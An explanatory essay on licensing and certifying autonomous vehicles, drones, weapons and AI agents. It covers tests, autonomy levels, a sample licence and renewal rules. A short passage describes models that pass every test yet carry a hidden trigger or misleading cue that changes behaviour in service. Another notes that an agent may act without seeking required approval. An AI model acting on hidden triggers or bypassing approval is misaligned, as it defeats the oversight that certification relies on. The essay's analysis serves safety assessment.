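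A crash in San Francisco shows how serious such an omission can be. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. According to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026), its software didn't detect that she was trapped underneath, so it began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally correct, and a driving test doesn't need to assess whether a human candidate would first check for someone under the car.

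London and Danks (2018) wrote in *Regulating autonomous vehicles* that driver licensing depends on the assumption that some knowledge and success on a simple test course are enough to predict how a person will handle almost any road. They wrote that no regulatory system could yet assess whether an autonomous vehicle would do what drivers do in vague or unfamiliar situations.

### Can a driving test show maturity?

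Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, argues that passing a road test should not be enough to license a self-driving car. He points out that a young American driver must also be 16. A 12-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows every rule can't get a licence, because society also expects drivers to have some maturity. A few minutes on the road can show that a car is unsafe if it makes a serious mistake, but not that it has the judgement of even an average adult.

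One reply is that age is only a rough guide to maturity, and that testers can examine the abilities it is supposed to indicate. Koopman's own description of maturity suggests what they would have to test explicitly. For the delivery vehicle and its operator, the tests might include:

- **Noticing that something is wrong:** The camera picture freezes, or the flagger's sign and gestures conflict, and no alert sounds.
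- **Reaching a safe state:** The vehicle hits something, and the safe response is to stay where it is.
- **Recognising unfitness:** Dirt gradually covers a camera, or the operator has worked too long to continue safely.
- **Improvising:** The flagger has left, and a passer-by is directing the traffic.
- **Allowing for other people's mistakes:** A driver ignores the flagger and comes through the closed lane.

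The vehicle could handle some of these cases alone, but in others it would have to call an operator, who would then need to handle the problem well. The company should decide before the test which of them is responsible for each case, so that it can tell whether the vehicle or the operator needs to improve.

The reply only partly succeeds, because testers can stage only the surprises they think of. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) provides evidence of this from naval aviation. The US Navy clears an aircraft as safe on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot is largely trusting that pilot's decisions when something unusual happens. Costello broke down what qualified pilots do into basic requirements, then analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter landing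 system. The system could do the task in controlled conditions but failed in conditions its developers hadn't anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement.

Koopman would replace the age requirement with evidence of careful engineering. An authority would examine how a company designed, reviewed and tested its software, and a good driving test result couldn't make up for poor engineering. This is compatible with the framework of Tate and colleagues, who count the development process as evidence. According to The Straits Times, the UN's new rules for autonomous vehicles similarly require audited safety management and continuous monitoring as well as testing.

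Koopman's objection therefore holds against a licence based only on a road test, but not against a narrow licence that also requires evidence about engineering, tests of the listed abilities and a way to get help. Careful engineering can't guarantee judgement in an unforeseen situation either, so the company would still rely on its vehicles to recognise when they need help.

Staged licences are useful for machines for a different reason than for young drivers. Many places let new drivers practise in easy conditions before they drive at night or carry passengers. Fortune (2015) reported the argument that this wouldn't help a driverless car, because driving in good weather doesn't make it better in bad weather. Unless the car learns from experience, it needs new software. Staged licensing is still reasonable for the drone, because each flight in light winds adds to the evidence about it, even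 if the drone itself doesn't improve.

### Right results for the wrong reasons

An examiner who sees a person stop for a flagger in an orange jacket can assume that she would also stop for one in green. The same assumption may be false for a machine, and test results alone can't always show that it is false.

Suppose a vehicle calculates a score *s* for each scene and drives on if the score is positive. A second vehicle uses this score instead:

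*s* + *W* × *v*

*W* is a large positive number, and *v* is 1 if the flagger's jacket is green and 0 otherwise. If every flagger in the test wears orange, *v* is always 0, so the two vehicles calculate the same scores and act identically, with the same accuracy and confidence. If 10% of the flaggers on real streets wear green, and half of those are holding traffic, the second vehicle will wrongly drive on at 5% of roadworks.

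Shakhovska and colleagues prove a general theorem that two models can agree on every measure testers could calculate from the test cases, the correct answers and the models' outputs, yet differ in how they reach their decisions and how well they work in service. Any test that uses only this data would do no better than chance at telling the two models apart.

The theorem proves that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common. Testers who thought to include a green jacket could expose the second vehicle. But the same structure appears in real problems, such as a hidden trigger planted by an attacker or a misleading cue that is rare in testing and common in service.

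One response is to examine how the system reaches its decisions. Tate wants testers to be able to tell why a vehicle hit a tree. The vehicle may have failed to detect the tree, failed to classify it as a tree, or lacked the information that trees are solid. It may also have planned a bad path, or hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. These failures need different remedies, and a system that avoids trees for the right reasons is more likely to avoid trees that were not in its tests.

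Outsiders often can't inspect how a commercial system works, so Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits at the developer's premises or agreements that give independent evaluators access. Even with access, someone still has to recognise that a dependence on jacket colour is dangerous. A licensing authority should therefore ask for evidence of why the system behaves as it does and still limit the licence to conditions similar to those in the tests.

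### What authorities and researchers propose

The Department of Defense recommends two methods based on human qualification in its 2025 guidebook. With *human performance standards*, testers use the standards people already have to meet as a baseline for the machine. With *task-based certification*, they assess whether a system can do whole tasks instead of checking requirements one at a time. They break complex tasks into smaller ones, certify the system for those it does well, and add others as it improves.

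The department acknowledges limits to both approaches. Suitable human standards may not exist or may not apply to an autonomous system, and some need an expert to interpret them. A van driver at the roadworks can make eye contact with the flagger, but no established standard covers someone who directs the van from a screen while watching five others. Task-based certification needs realistic scenarios, which are expensive to build, and some judgements about complex decisions will be subjective. It also assumes that the system will keep improving, though some uses don't require improvement.

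The department also wants certification standards to evolve with the technology. That makes sense if testers learn to measure something better. But if they lower a standard because no system can meet it, later certificates will mean less than earlier ones.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has written about adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons would achieve more than "meaningful human control". People under time pressure often make poor decisions. In 1994, US fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings would have people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under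 what conditions. Rigorous tests would then have to show that a weapon designed to find moving or unexpected targets does so significantly better than people in similar circumstances.

Her standard is demanding, but it compares the weapon with people working without it. Where an operator supervises the weapon, testers would also need to measure how well the two perform together.

*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, similarly told Fortune (2024) that a basic driver's test would help developers meet less resistance from cities, though he acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

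Public trust is a poor reason to prefer one test to another, because a familiar test could raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. A driving exam is worthwhile if it also finds faults. Mcity has one with about 50 road tests, plus a separate test of how the software handles especially dangerous scenarios. Mcity wrote in The Hill that the road tests had found several faults in commercial systems, which required software changes to fix.

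For AI agents that act on computers, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose "autonomy certificates". A certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. They define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | The user's role |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
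| 2 | Plans and works with the agent, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approves important actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Watches, with only an emergency off switch |

The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run private tests and either issue a certificate or ask for changes.

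Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, testers repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. If the required rate is 80%, an agent that achieves 62% alone, 71% with approvals and 84% with advice would count as level 3.

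This procedure measures how little help an agent needs, but a certificate is supposed to limit how independently the agent acts. An agent that needs advice to do well may still go ahead without asking for it, so the certifying body also has to test whether the agent stops when it should. A level 4 certificate does not show that users will read what they approve, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open.

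A single level may also be too broad for an agent with many jobs. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should be specific to each task, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to pay for them. The delivery company could combine the two ideas by allowing its agent to work at level 4 when it fixes the script that counts late releases, but only at level 1 when it deletes camera recordings.

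### A licence for the delivery vehicle and its operator

Before an authority can license the delivery vehicle and its remote operator, the company has to solve the staffing problem in its release requirement. With 12 vehicles, an operator who always finishes her current call first can reach at most 40% of waiting vehicles within 30 seconds. Each vehicle's calls take up a fifteenth of her time, so with *n* vehicles the share is at most:

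1 − 0.75 × *n*/15

That gives 70% for six vehicles. Even with a single vehicle it gives only 95%, which would leave no room for a mistake. The company can't meet the requirement just by giving each operator fewer vehicles.

The company could instead send each release request to any operator who is free. With six vehicles each, operators are busy 40% of the time. If four are on duty and their calls are independent, all four are busy only about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The company could then tolerate late or wrong decisions on another 2.4% of requests and still reach 95%.

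With that arrangement, the licence might look like this (all the limits are invented):

| Term | Sample licence |
|---|---|
| Holder | The company's vehicles with software version 5, its standard console and its approved operators, working together |
| Tasks | Delivering parcels, and passing single-lane roadworks controlled by a flagger |
| Not included | Roadworks with temporary traffic lights, and roads where police are directing traffic |
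| Conditions | Daylight, dry weather or light rain, speed limits up to 30 mph, and a video delay below 0.2 seconds |
| Operating mode | The vehicle drives, and the operator releases it, holds it or approves a path. Operators may not steer remotely |
| Operators | Standard training on version 5, at least 20 shifts, and a staged failure handled correctly in the past six months |
| Workload | At most six vehicles and 12 two-minute calls an hour for each operator, with at least four operators on duty |
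| Standard | At least 95% correct release or hold decisions within 30 seconds, and wrong releases in no more than 0.5% of cases where the vehicle should wait |
| Outside these limits | Vehicles stop at the nearest safe place, and no new trips begin |
| Expiry | 12 months |

The separate limit on wrong releases prevents the company from offsetting dangerous decisions with quick ones. Compliance with this limit is also much harder to demonstrate, since it would require about 600 independent trials with no wrong releases, and more if the same operators repeat the test.

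The company should enforce limits automatically where possible. A console can prevent an operator from taking on a seventh vehicle, and a rain sensor can stop new trips. Limits that depend on people noticing something, such as a police officer directing traffic outside the camera's view, need their own tests.

The staffing calculation assumes that calls are independent, which would be false in a power cut like San Francisco's. The authority could add a rule that no new trip may begin while any call has been waiting for more than two minutes. This would keep new trips from adding to the backlog, though it wouldn't help vehicles already on the road.

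### Expiry and renewal

An expiry date covers gradual changes, such as fading skills and new road layouts. Sudden changes need rules of their own. For the delivery company, these might be:

| Event | Effect on the licence | How the company restores it |
|---|---|---|
| A software update changes what the vehicle does in recorded roadworks | Doesn't cover the new version at roadworks | Tests operators on the changed cases and a sample of the others |
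| The console gets a new layout | Doesn't cover the new console | Retrains operators and repeats the full test |
| An operator is away for three months | Doesn't cover that operator | Gives her a refresher and a staged failure |
| Only three operators are on duty | Doesn't cover new trips | Brings in a fourth |
| An operator releases a vehicle into a closed lane | Suspended at roadworks | Finds the cause, corrects it and tests again |
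| The company leaves important facts out of an incident report | Revoked | Applies again from the beginning |

The last rule is severe because the authority relies on the company for much of its evidence. Cruise's crash report left out that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Bauranov writes that this omission set off the events that led to the suspension of Cruise's permit, its chief executive's resignation and General Motors' decision to close the business.

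Companies may object that they update software too often for this to work. If the delivery company released an update every two weeks and ran 300 trials on each, it would need 7,800 trials a year. Running 40 trials on the cases that each update changed would reduce that to 1,040. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest faster renewal for minor updates to an agent, although any change to its tools or surroundings could invalidate its certificate.

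The developer alone shouldn't decide which updates are minor, because a small code change can have a large effect on operators. The authority could keep its own set of recorded roadworks and compare the old and new versions' decisions on them. It would also need regular tests with operators, since an update that only removes errors can still make operators less watchful. For an agent that keeps learning, Tate and colleagues suggest testing at intervals, after particular events, or both. A monitoring program could also trigger a recall if the system's decisions start to depart from the standard.

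Renewal can widen a licence as well as preserve it. After a year of daytime deliveries, the company might apply to work in heavier rain or after dark, and later in both together, as with wind and terrain for the drone. Tate and colleagues note that a system that has learned in service might be reset to its original state if new tests support a narrower range than before. The company can't do this with its operators, so it would have to retrain them or accept tighter limits.

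Operators may also need two kinds of renewal test. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) asks whether professionals should have to show that they are competent both with and without AI assistance. For the delivery company, the assisted test is more important because it matches the job. But an operator who can no longer judge a path without the vehicle's suggestion is unlikely to notice when that suggestion is wrong. The company could test unassisted judgment by hiding the suggested path in some of the staged roadworks and asking the operator to choose one.
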